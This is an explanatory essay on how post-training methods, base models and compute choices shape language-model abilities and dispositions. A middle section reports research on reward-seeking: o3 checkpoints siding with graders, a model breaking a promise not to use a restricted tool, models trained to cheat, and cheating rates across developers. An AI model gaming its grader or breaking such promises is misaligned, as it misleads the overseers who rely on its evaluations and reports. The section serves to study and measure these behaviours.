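If RL mostly makes good solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), by Aayush Karan and Yilun Du, proposes raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α and sampling from the resulting distribution. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Unlike the usual practice of favouring the most likely next token, this method can favour an unlikely first step that leads to one very likely solution.

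Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, because that would require listing every possible answer. The algorithm writes an answer, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the rewrite according to the probabilities of the two versions. It repeats this many times as the answer grows. Karan and Du report single-attempt results about as good as RL's, and sometimes better.

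Zhang and colleagues repeated the method on other models, with these results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3:

| Test | Ordinary sampling (%) | Power sampling (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

The claim that sampling matches RL does not hold as a general rule, although power sampling might do better with a higher token limit. Across three models, it recovered between 18 and 27 percent of RL's gain on MATH-500. Its gain on AIME 2025 disappears when compared with always taking the most likely next token, which scored 13.3 percent. The researchers limited every answer to 8,192 tokens, and the share of AIME answers that ended without a result rose from 12 to 22 percent.

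The method needs no training, but it uses a lot of inference compute. Zhang and colleagues used 16 blocks of text and 10 rewrites per block. If each rewrite replaces half of the text so far on average, the model writes about 40 times as many tokens as it would for one ordinary answer.

### Evolution strategies and random changes

RL normally works out how each parameter affected the result and adjusts it accordingly. Evolution strategies skip that calculation. The developer makes a number of copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, scores the copies on the task, and moves the original toward the noise that scored well:

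θ ← θ + (η/N) Σ sᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the set of parameters, N the number of copies, εᵢ the noise added to copy i, sᵢ its score relative to the others, and η the step size. Most researchers assumed this could not work with billions of parameters, because there are so many directions in which to change them. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that it could, by fine-tuning all the parameters of language models of that size.

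Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and removed the gradual improvement too. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 copies of a trained model with random noise, tests each on 200 training problems and keeps the best 50. Those 50 then answer new questions by majority vote. The researchers compared this with evolution strategies and two RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, at equal training compute. The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were as follows:

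| Method | Countdown (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | MBPP (%) | USPTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.0 | 79.8 | 58.6 | 69.5 | 38.5 |
| PPO | 35.3 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 83.2 | 64.6 | 77.0 | 49.7 |
| Evolution strategies | 55.6 | 85.8 | 61.9 | 77.2 | 52.9 |
| RandOpt, with 50 votes | 58.4 | 87.1 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 42.3 |

In Countdown, the model must write an equation that reaches a target from given numbers. In MBPP it writes short Python programs, and in USPTO it identifies the type of a chemical reaction. The four methods are within about 7 points of each other on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MBPP. The two gradient-free methods are far ahead on Countdown, but RandOpt is the weakest of the four on USPTO. Starting from the base version of OLMo3, a fully open 7-billion-parameter model, RandOpt beat both RL algorithms on all four mathematics tests but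 fell far behind on programming, scoring 40.5 percent on MBPP compared with 58.5 percent for GRPO.

Gan and Isola's explanation is that a large pretrained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, so many small random changes improve it at one task or another. On GSM8K, the share of random changes that matched or beat the original model rose from 0 percent at half a billion parameters to 64 percent at 32 billion. The method fails completely on an untrained network, which has no such specialists around it.

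The comparison favors RandOpt because it uses 50 answers per question, while the RL models use one. On Countdown with an OLMo3 model, voting over 50 answers raised PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies to about 79 percent each, fairly close to RandOpt's 85. Some of RandOpt's gain also comes from formatting. Under a strict check of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K, better formatting contributed 19.0 points and corrected reasoning 12.3. GRPO's gain had a similar mix. RandOpt's 50 models can be distilled into one, though. This took about 2 percent of the training compute, and the single model still scored 84.3 percent on GSM8K.

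Later work casts doubt on the thickets themselves. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then matched or beat them on most reasoning tasks without changing the model's parameters. They added a fixed random bias to the model's next-token scores, then selected and voted as before. RandOpt's gains may therefore come mostly from varied answers plus selection. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried a smaller search on 18 models and checked the 20 best changes for each on fresh GSM8K problems. On average, 4 of the 20 still helped, and in 6 models none did.

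The amount of training in these comparisons matters as much as the scores. By Gan and Isola's formula, 5,000 copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each answering 200 questions with up to 1,024 tokens per question, need at most 6 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about a thousandth of the compute I estimate for DeepSeek's RL run on the 32-billion-parameter model.

The methods may perform similarly at this budget because all of them are making the easiest improvements. Gan and Isola found that RandOpt's results level off as the number of copies grows, and they leave open how far it can go beyond the original model's abilities.

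For short problems with checkable answers, post-training methods are largely interchangeable for early gains, but less so for later ones. On the hardest tests, distillation from a strong teacher did much better than applying RL directly to the small model, and RL did much better than sampling. Models with equal scores may also have different skills. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that RL can teach a model the intended strategy for its training problems, but that the same model may fall back on a brittle one when the subject changes.

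### Long tasks

The difference between eliciting an ability and creating one matters much less in practice when tasks are long. If a task takes 200 steps and a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it will complete the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 99 percent, the model will complete the task in 13 percent of attempts. RL has only made correct steps more likely, but no realistic amount of sampling from the original model would have had the same effect.

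Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might add more when a model interacts with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool. They trained one copy of the model with RL and fine-tuned another on expert examples, using the same 200 problems. They then gave the original model and both copies 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions that needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The RL copy solved 81, the original 77 and the fine-tuned copy 73. On mathematics, which was not in the training, RL did not change the total number of problems solved.

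The evidence for RL's advantage over the original model is weak. RL gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time. The evidence for its advantage over fine-tuning is stronger, since the RL copy solved nine questions that the fine-tuned copy missed, while the reverse happened only once. But the researchers built the expert examples from the dataset's annotations, so the comparison is weak evidence about distillation from a capable agent. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that RL agents stayed ahead of the base model as the number of attempts grew, which did not happen in most of the mathematics experiments.

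Developers of software agents tend to combine the methods. *SWE-Master* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on about 60,000 examples of long programming work before starting RL. An agent that already finishes some tasks gives RL more to reinforce. Distillation, in turn, is limited by the quality of the teacher. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) left out a planned experiment on long research tasks because the teacher was only 4.6 points better than the student.

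No one has yet shown that the methods without gradients can replace RL here. Repeated sampling helps only if something can identify the successful attempt, and an agent that has deleted a file or sent a message can't always start again. RandOpt's majority vote works when the answer is a number or a category, but if 50 agents each write a program, the programs will all differ, and Gan and Isola acknowledge that it is unclear how to combine such outputs. Evolution strategies avoid this problem because they need only a final score for each run. In the comparison above, however, they used about a million runs of at most 1,024 tokens each, and an agent's run can be far longer. This doesn't rule them out, since RL also needs many runs, but their success on short puzzles is little reason to expect success on work that lasts for hours. Distillation is a more credible substitute for RL on long tasks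 if the developer has access to a better agent than their own.

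## When does the route leave a lasting difference?

Most experiments that compare post-training methods start from a Qwen2.5 model, so they can't show how much the base model matters. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can matter a great deal. Two base models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, both started out poor at the Countdown number puzzle. After 250 steps of the same RL, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

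### Same reinforcement learning, different base models

The researchers examined four habits as a possible cause: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. The Qwen base model showed all four more often than Llama did, so RL had more to reinforce. Size alone did not produce the habits, since even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely abandoned a failing approach.

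Researchers tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama on examples of the habits before RL. Llama then improved as much as Qwen during RL. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, and filler text of the same length did not help, so neither correct answers nor longer outputs explain the gain.

They also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text chosen because it contained the habits. This version also matched Qwen after RL, while a control version trained on text without the habits improved little. A larger Qwen model had rewritten both sets of text, so imitation of Qwen's style can't explain the difference between the two versions.

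The base model therefore changed the result by a factor of two, but a small correction removed the difference. The largest K2-Horizon model's pretraining text was almost two million times as large as the correction. This evidence comes from a single puzzle, and other tasks may depend on habits that are harder to identify.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied what a base model must have been trained on for RL to work. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

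Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL raised the share of these problems that the models could solve in a single attempt, but not the share they could solve within 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, extended what it could do, with gains of up to 42 percent at 128 attempts. In the Qwen experiments, RL also added abilities when the training problems were just within reach.

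In another experiment, the researchers set the same kinds of problem in a different story, such as one about teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos. When the new story made up 0.1 percent or less of the pretraining data, RL on a mixture of both stories did not transfer the skill to the new one. At 1 percent, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations, although the new story's pretraining examples had only two. In a run of 10 billion tokens, these shares are 10 million and 100 million tokens. The experiment varied only the pretraining data, so it does not show that the model had to see the new story during pretraining rather than later.

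The division of compute between stages also mattered. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems. Spending most of the compute on mid-training and a little on RL gave the best single-attempt results on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems needed mostly RL. These results come from tiny models in an artificial setting, but they show how two developers could spend the same compute on the same base model and get different abilities.

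### Can later training make up for a poor start?

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye et al., 2025) tested this on a larger scale by pretraining four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, code and mathematics. For the other three, a fifth of the text was questions with worked answers, from a large and varied collection, a small high-quality one, or both. All four were then fine-tuned on the high-quality collection. The model pretrained on neither collection and the one pretrained on both also received RL.

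| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | 52.7 | 34.0 | not tested |
| Small, high-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 | not tested |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 | not tested |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

Each column averages a different set of tests, so the scores are comparable only within a column. After RL, the model with both collections scored 45.2 percent on AIME 2024, against 12.3 percent for the model with neither. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was less than 4 points, and both models scored close to chance.

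Akter and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning cannot fully replace early reasoning data. Their results show only that doubling the fine-tuning was not enough, which is a weaker claim. The early data came to about 200 billion tokens. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, or 24 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 tokens each, so even the doubled amount was probably much smaller than the early data. Doubling the fine-tuning added about 4 points. If each further doubling added the same, the model without early reasoning data would need about four more doublings to match the best model.

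Returns might well shrink before then. When the researchers doubled another model's fine-tuning data by adding examples of mixed quality, its average score hardly changed and its mathematics score fell by 5 points. A fair test would give two models the same amount of the same reasoning data, one early in training and the other late. Until someone runs that test, the existing experiment is good evidence that the effect of a poor start lasts through a normal amount of post-training, but not that it is permanent.

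### When more pretraining makes a worse model

More pretraining can also make later training less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on following instructions and about 2 percent lower on school science questions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It was no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

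Those checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was still falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To remove this difference, the researchers trained much smaller models from scratch, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. The longer the pretraining, the more a fixed amount of fine-tuning or random noise damaged what the model had learned.

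They explain the effect with a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the network's error by σ². It also gives later changes something new to damage. If noise with variance γ² disturbs the parameters of a network of width d, the added feature changes the total error by about

(2dγ² − σ)σ

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the disturbed network's error by 3, because it removes 4 but lets the disturbance add 1. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 raises the error by 0.06. Late in pretraining, only weak features remain to be learned, so more pretraining eventually makes the disturbed network worse, even while the undisturbed one is still improving.

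A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage, but it can also prevent the model from learning the new task well. The effect on OLMo-1B was small, and the researchers found none in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The damage to OLMo-1B appeared after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 690. If this ratio determines when the damage begins, large models may still be some way from it, but nobody has established that it does.

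### Equal scores, different histories

Two of the models that Akter and colleagues trained had the same average score after pretraining, 64.1 percent. One was pretrained on only the large, varied reasoning collection, and the other on both that collection and a high-quality one. After identical fine-tuning, their scores were 4 points apart. Some of that gap may come from repetition, because the fine-tuning data was the same high-quality collection that the second model was pretrained on. Still, tests of the base models did not indicate that one would gain more than the other.

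The route can also determine how hard it is to give a model an ability it lacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on complete data and some on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the training compute and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities.

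The researchers compared the filtered models with models trained on the unfiltered data and then post-trained to suppress the hazardous knowledge. The two approaches worked about equally well on ordinary tests, but the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text weakened the suppression, so a user could undo it by accident. The same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge.

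The filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it in a document, whereas suppression made this harder. The two methods worked better together, although no combination withstood every attack. The experiment tested fairly weak models on exam-style questions, so it does not show whether a much stronger model could work out the missing facts from the rest of biology.

A cleaner experiment used harmless skills. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

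A third model started from random parameters and also learned to copy the English-only model. It later learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. The bilingual model's parameters had evidently kept something useful for Korean that its outputs no longer showed. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the missing skills were multiplication and division.

Two models can behave alike but differ internally, and here the practical difference was how much training each would need to use Korean. Neither the English-only model nor the altered bilingual one could use it, so a test of their abilities would have given the same result for both.

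Distillation into a new network can remove this kind of leftover capability, because the student learns only what the teacher's outputs show. When Lee and colleagues suppressed a skill and then distilled the model into a new one, the skill came back much more slowly. Training a new model takes a lot of compute, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model with noise and repairing it by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the compute.

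### Reinforcement learning and reward-seeking

Dispositions can also change during training. A reward-seeking model does what it predicts its grader will reward, even when its user or developer wants something else. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a capable model may not accept a prompt's description of what the grader rewards, and its written reasoning does not always match its behavior.

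Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed the model's beliefs instead. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

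grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader rewards it and the leadership opposes it) − (rate when the grader opposes it and the leadership prefers it)

If the first copy uses the style 70 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap near zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. The researchers repeated the test with users and a fictional EU regulation in place of the leadership.

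They applied the method to checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and changed much less. If the more capable checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, these gaps should have grown too.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one. A good honesty score from such a model may show only that it expects the grader to reward honesty.

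The researchers checked the measure on models with known habits. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points on one coding style, and a version trained to cheat on its tasks had a gap of 86 points. The gap changed far less in a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly.

The o3 result comes from a single run, in which later checkpoints were both more capable and more reward-seeking. The result therefore shows that a disposition can change as RL continues, but not that two routes to the same ability produce different dispositions. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

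### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

RL can make a trait more common even though nobody rewards it. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts show some trait, and attempts succeed at a rate s₁ with the trait and s₀ without it. In a simple model of RL,

change in p per step ∝ p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)

The right-hand side is the covariance between the trait and success. Biologists use the same relation, the Price equation, to describe how traits spread through a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests it on a small artificial policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a trait correlated with quality also became more common. A negatively correlated trait became rarer, and a trait that no action displayed could not change.

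The equation also shows why a model's state before RL matters. If a trait raises the success rate by 10 points, it spreads about 21 times as fast when it starts in 30 percent of attempts as when it starts in 1 percent. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer effect. Geodesic therefore concentrates on the traits that pretraining, mid-training and early fine-tuning give a model before heavy RL. Two base models with equal scores could develop different dispositions under the same RL if one already showed a trait more often.

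*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures. *Physics of RL*, a post based on a toy model, proposes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. One plausible reason is that working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any graded task, while a trick learned in one environment may not work in another.

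A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own trick, and one unit of training there multiplies the trick's odds by e, about 2.7. Reward-seeking gains half as much on the logarithmic scale, but it gains in every environment. It also starts out 10,000 times rarer than any of the tricks. A developer has 40 units of training to spend:

- With one environment, the trick gains 40 and reward-seeking gains 20, so reward-seeking falls even further behind.
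- With ten environments, each trick gains only 4 while reward-seeking still gains 20. Its net gain of 16 outweighs the initial handicap of 9.2 (the natural logarithm of 10,000), and it ends up about 900 times as common as each trick.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training is varied enough, however rare it is at the start. In practice there is probably a limit to how rare it can be, because a trait that never appears in the sampled attempts can't spread.

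Honestly trying to do what the user wants is also a strategy that works almost everywhere. Reward-seeking does better only where the grader rewards something else, such as a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Variety may therefore favour general strategies, while grading mistakes determine which one wins. The o3 run can't separate these causes, because the researchers did not vary either independently.

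According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic tested the effect of bad grading by training a version of Claude Opus on the worst RL environments it could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. It did no worse than the regular Opus on alignment tests that had nothing to do with grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to misbehave on those tests too by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. An inspector who tested the model only in ordinary conversations would have missed the difference.

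Training can also improve a model's dispositions. OpenAI added a small share of conversations to its usual RL that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, cheating, health advice and related behaviour, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The added training also made these traits more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than they were in the baseline model.

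### Why abilities converge more than dispositions

Developers watch ability scores closely and add data and compute until the scores rise. Models trained by different routes therefore tend toward the same abilities, because a developer who finds a weakness like Llama's can train it away. Developers reduce differences in disposition this way only where they measure dispositions and train on the results. They do even less to reduce differences in how easily models change, since most tests measure a model as it is, not what a little more training would do to it. The route may therefore have little effect on what a model can do but a large effect on how it behaves and how easily it changes.

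Gray Swan's measurements of cheating fit this account. OpenAI models had the four lowest rates, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both at 4.1 percent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Models from several other companies had rates of at least 10 percent. Cheating thus seems to depend heavily on who trained the model, whereas a shared developer made little difference to how often two models' wrong answers agreed on the Helm leaderboard. The comparison is rough, because Gray Swan used just 25 scenarios and the two studies measured different things in different models.

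## How much compute do the alternative routes need?

Two routes to the same ability may differ in how much compute they use and when they use it. Training the model uses some of the compute, and running it uses more each time.

### Trading training for inference

A model trained with less compute can often match the score of one trained with more by using more inference compute per task, for example by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) examined several such techniques in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. Their rule of thumb was that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

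The curve is roughly L-shaped because training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*. At one end, the curve is almost vertical because the model has had too little training for extra reasoning to raise its score. At the other end, it is nearly flat because even a very well trained model has to process the question and generate an answer. Companies choose a point between these ends. A company that expects heavy use may train a smaller model on more text than usual so that each token takes less compute to produce, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains.

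In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated the exchange rate between training compute and inference compute for recent models by combining public test scores and token counts with estimates of training compute. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude) to score 70 percent on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. But the published token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of about 14 (1.2 orders of magnitude). Both figures fit the rule of thumb from 2023.

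A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so it uses less compute per token. Suppose two models follow the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, one trained with 10^25 FLOP and the other with 10^24. They will have about 290 billion and 91 billion parameters. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer from the larger model takes about 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP. An equally good 25,000-token answer from the smaller one takes about 4.6 × 10^15, or 8 times as much compute for 25 times as many tokens.

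The smaller model took 9 × 10^24 fewer FLOP to train but uses more compute per answer, so its total compute catches up with the larger model's after about 2.3 billion answers. A company with a billion users could reach that number within days. For someone who wants only a thousand answers, the route with less training takes far less compute overall.

### Where extra inference stops helping

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off in every period of model releases. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could generally use more of them before levelling off. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar pattern from a mathematical model of reasoning, in which accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute. If using ten times as many tokens adds 8 points,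 adding another 8 will take a hundred times the original number.

The levelling off is weaker evidence than it looks. The averages compare different models at different token counts, so they don't show how one model would perform with a larger token budget. They also leave out repeated attempts with a checker.

Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a closer comparison. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train but needs only about 1.4 times as much to generate each token, because it activates 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller one activates 3.6 billion. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget. From the same proportional increase in tokens, it also gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller model on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained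 more on tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers.

Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of extra tokens on harder and longer tasks. The order of the benchmarks fits this only roughly, and each slope comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort. If the suggestion is right, using extra tokens in place of training compute works least well on the tasks where people would most like to avoid a large training run.

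### Ord's argument about deployment

Toby Ord has argued that inference compute could let a modestly trained model perform like a much larger one. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he proposed a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which is nearly the level of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

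Ruiloba Portilla presents the new data as weakening this argument, but the exchange rate between training and inference compute is almost exactly Ord's. If one order of magnitude of training compute is worth 1.4 orders of inference compute, then one order of inference compute is worth 1/1.4, or 0.71, orders of training compute. The disagreement is over how far this rate holds. Ord's example requires it to hold across three orders of magnitude of training compute, while the GPQA comparison covers one, and the plateaus suggest that it would stop holding somewhere beyond that.

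Ord had named plateaus as the main limitation from the start. He also pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on a puzzle benchmark, with scores still rising. But o3 was a different and better trained model, so inference compute can't explain all of the improvement. A later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), says more cautiously that the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training, because they benefit from extra inference too.

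His argument remains strong when someone has only a few important tasks. Someone with a single question could let a model write trillions of tokens before using nearly as much compute as it took to train the model, provided the model could make use of that many tokens.

### Ord's argument about training data

The other argument concerns inference during training, where a developer gives a model a large inference budget, trains a new model to produce the same answers without it, and then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its network suggested moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. Training then made the network more likely to suggest the moves the search ranked highest, which made the next round of search stronger.

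Within three days of training, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, at an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee. Even in the best-known success of this method, training never made the extra inference for search unnecessary.

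A game of Go also has a definite winner, while language models get a comparably clear signal mainly in mathematics and programming. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory was known to have made the full cycle work for language models, which he considered a reason for doubt.

Ruiloba Portilla could not observe the cycle either, so looked for conditions that would make it affordable. Models have become smaller relative to their training compute, and the cost of reaching a given score on a combined index has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. (Another average, which leaves out one extreme result, gives a factor of 27.) These trends would also appear if companies just wanted cheap products, so they are weak evidence that anyone is using the method.

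Generating such data can also take much more compute than training on it. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates the text, and the developer keeps one token in 25. Producing a trillion usable tokens then takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, while training a model of the same size on them takes 6 × 10^23, about a tenth of the total.

### How fast does training get cheaper?

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach any given score. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, even when much of it comes from data. If efficiency triples every year, a score that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP will take 3 × 10^24 a year later and 10^24 the year after that.

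The classic estimate comes from Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who published *Algorithmic progress in language models* in 2024. They began with a standard formula for pretraining loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the lowest possible loss, and the other letters are constants. The researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year, and fitted the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a factor of 2 to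 6, citing a 2024 study.

Those models came before reasoning models, and newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates and adds its author's own guess:

| Estimate | Stage | Reduction in compute per year | Range |
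|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining | about 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, two ways of averaging | mostly pretraining | 16 or 57 times | not given |
| MIRI, overall guess | all training | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, overall guess | all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls after a model first reaches that score. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the result is possible, can copy the methods, and can train on the leader's outputs.

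The data are also thin. MIRI drew a separate line for each of several score levels, and the slopes ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year. The steepest line covers only seven months. A commenter on the post took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and attributed the high average to Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which used a lot of compute for their ability. Removing them lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

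Some of the measured gain probably comes from trading training compute for compute at run time. Reasoning models need less training to reach a given score partly because they write much longer answers, so counting only training compute overstates the efficiency gain. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some tests as they would have with ten times more pretraining compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) avoids this problem by tracking the price of running a model that reaches a given score, although it leaves out the cost of training. That price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3 in open models.

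Most estimates also assume that all developers are equally efficient at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It estimates that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If efficiency across the industry triples every year, a gain that large takes more than three years.

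These figures exclude any teacher model's compute, which matters for Microsoft because it trained its Phi models partly on text generated by other models. Progress shared by all developers was much slower, at a factor of 7.5 over the whole period, or roughly 3.5 a year.

### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which inventions produced the historical gains. The rate estimated in 2024 implies that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when the researchers tested the main improvements on small models, they found a combined gain of less than 10 times. Published estimates for improvements they did not test added less than another factor of 10.

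They then compared architectures at several sizes. The LSTM, which was standard before 2017, processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which replaced it, can access all the earlier tokens directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

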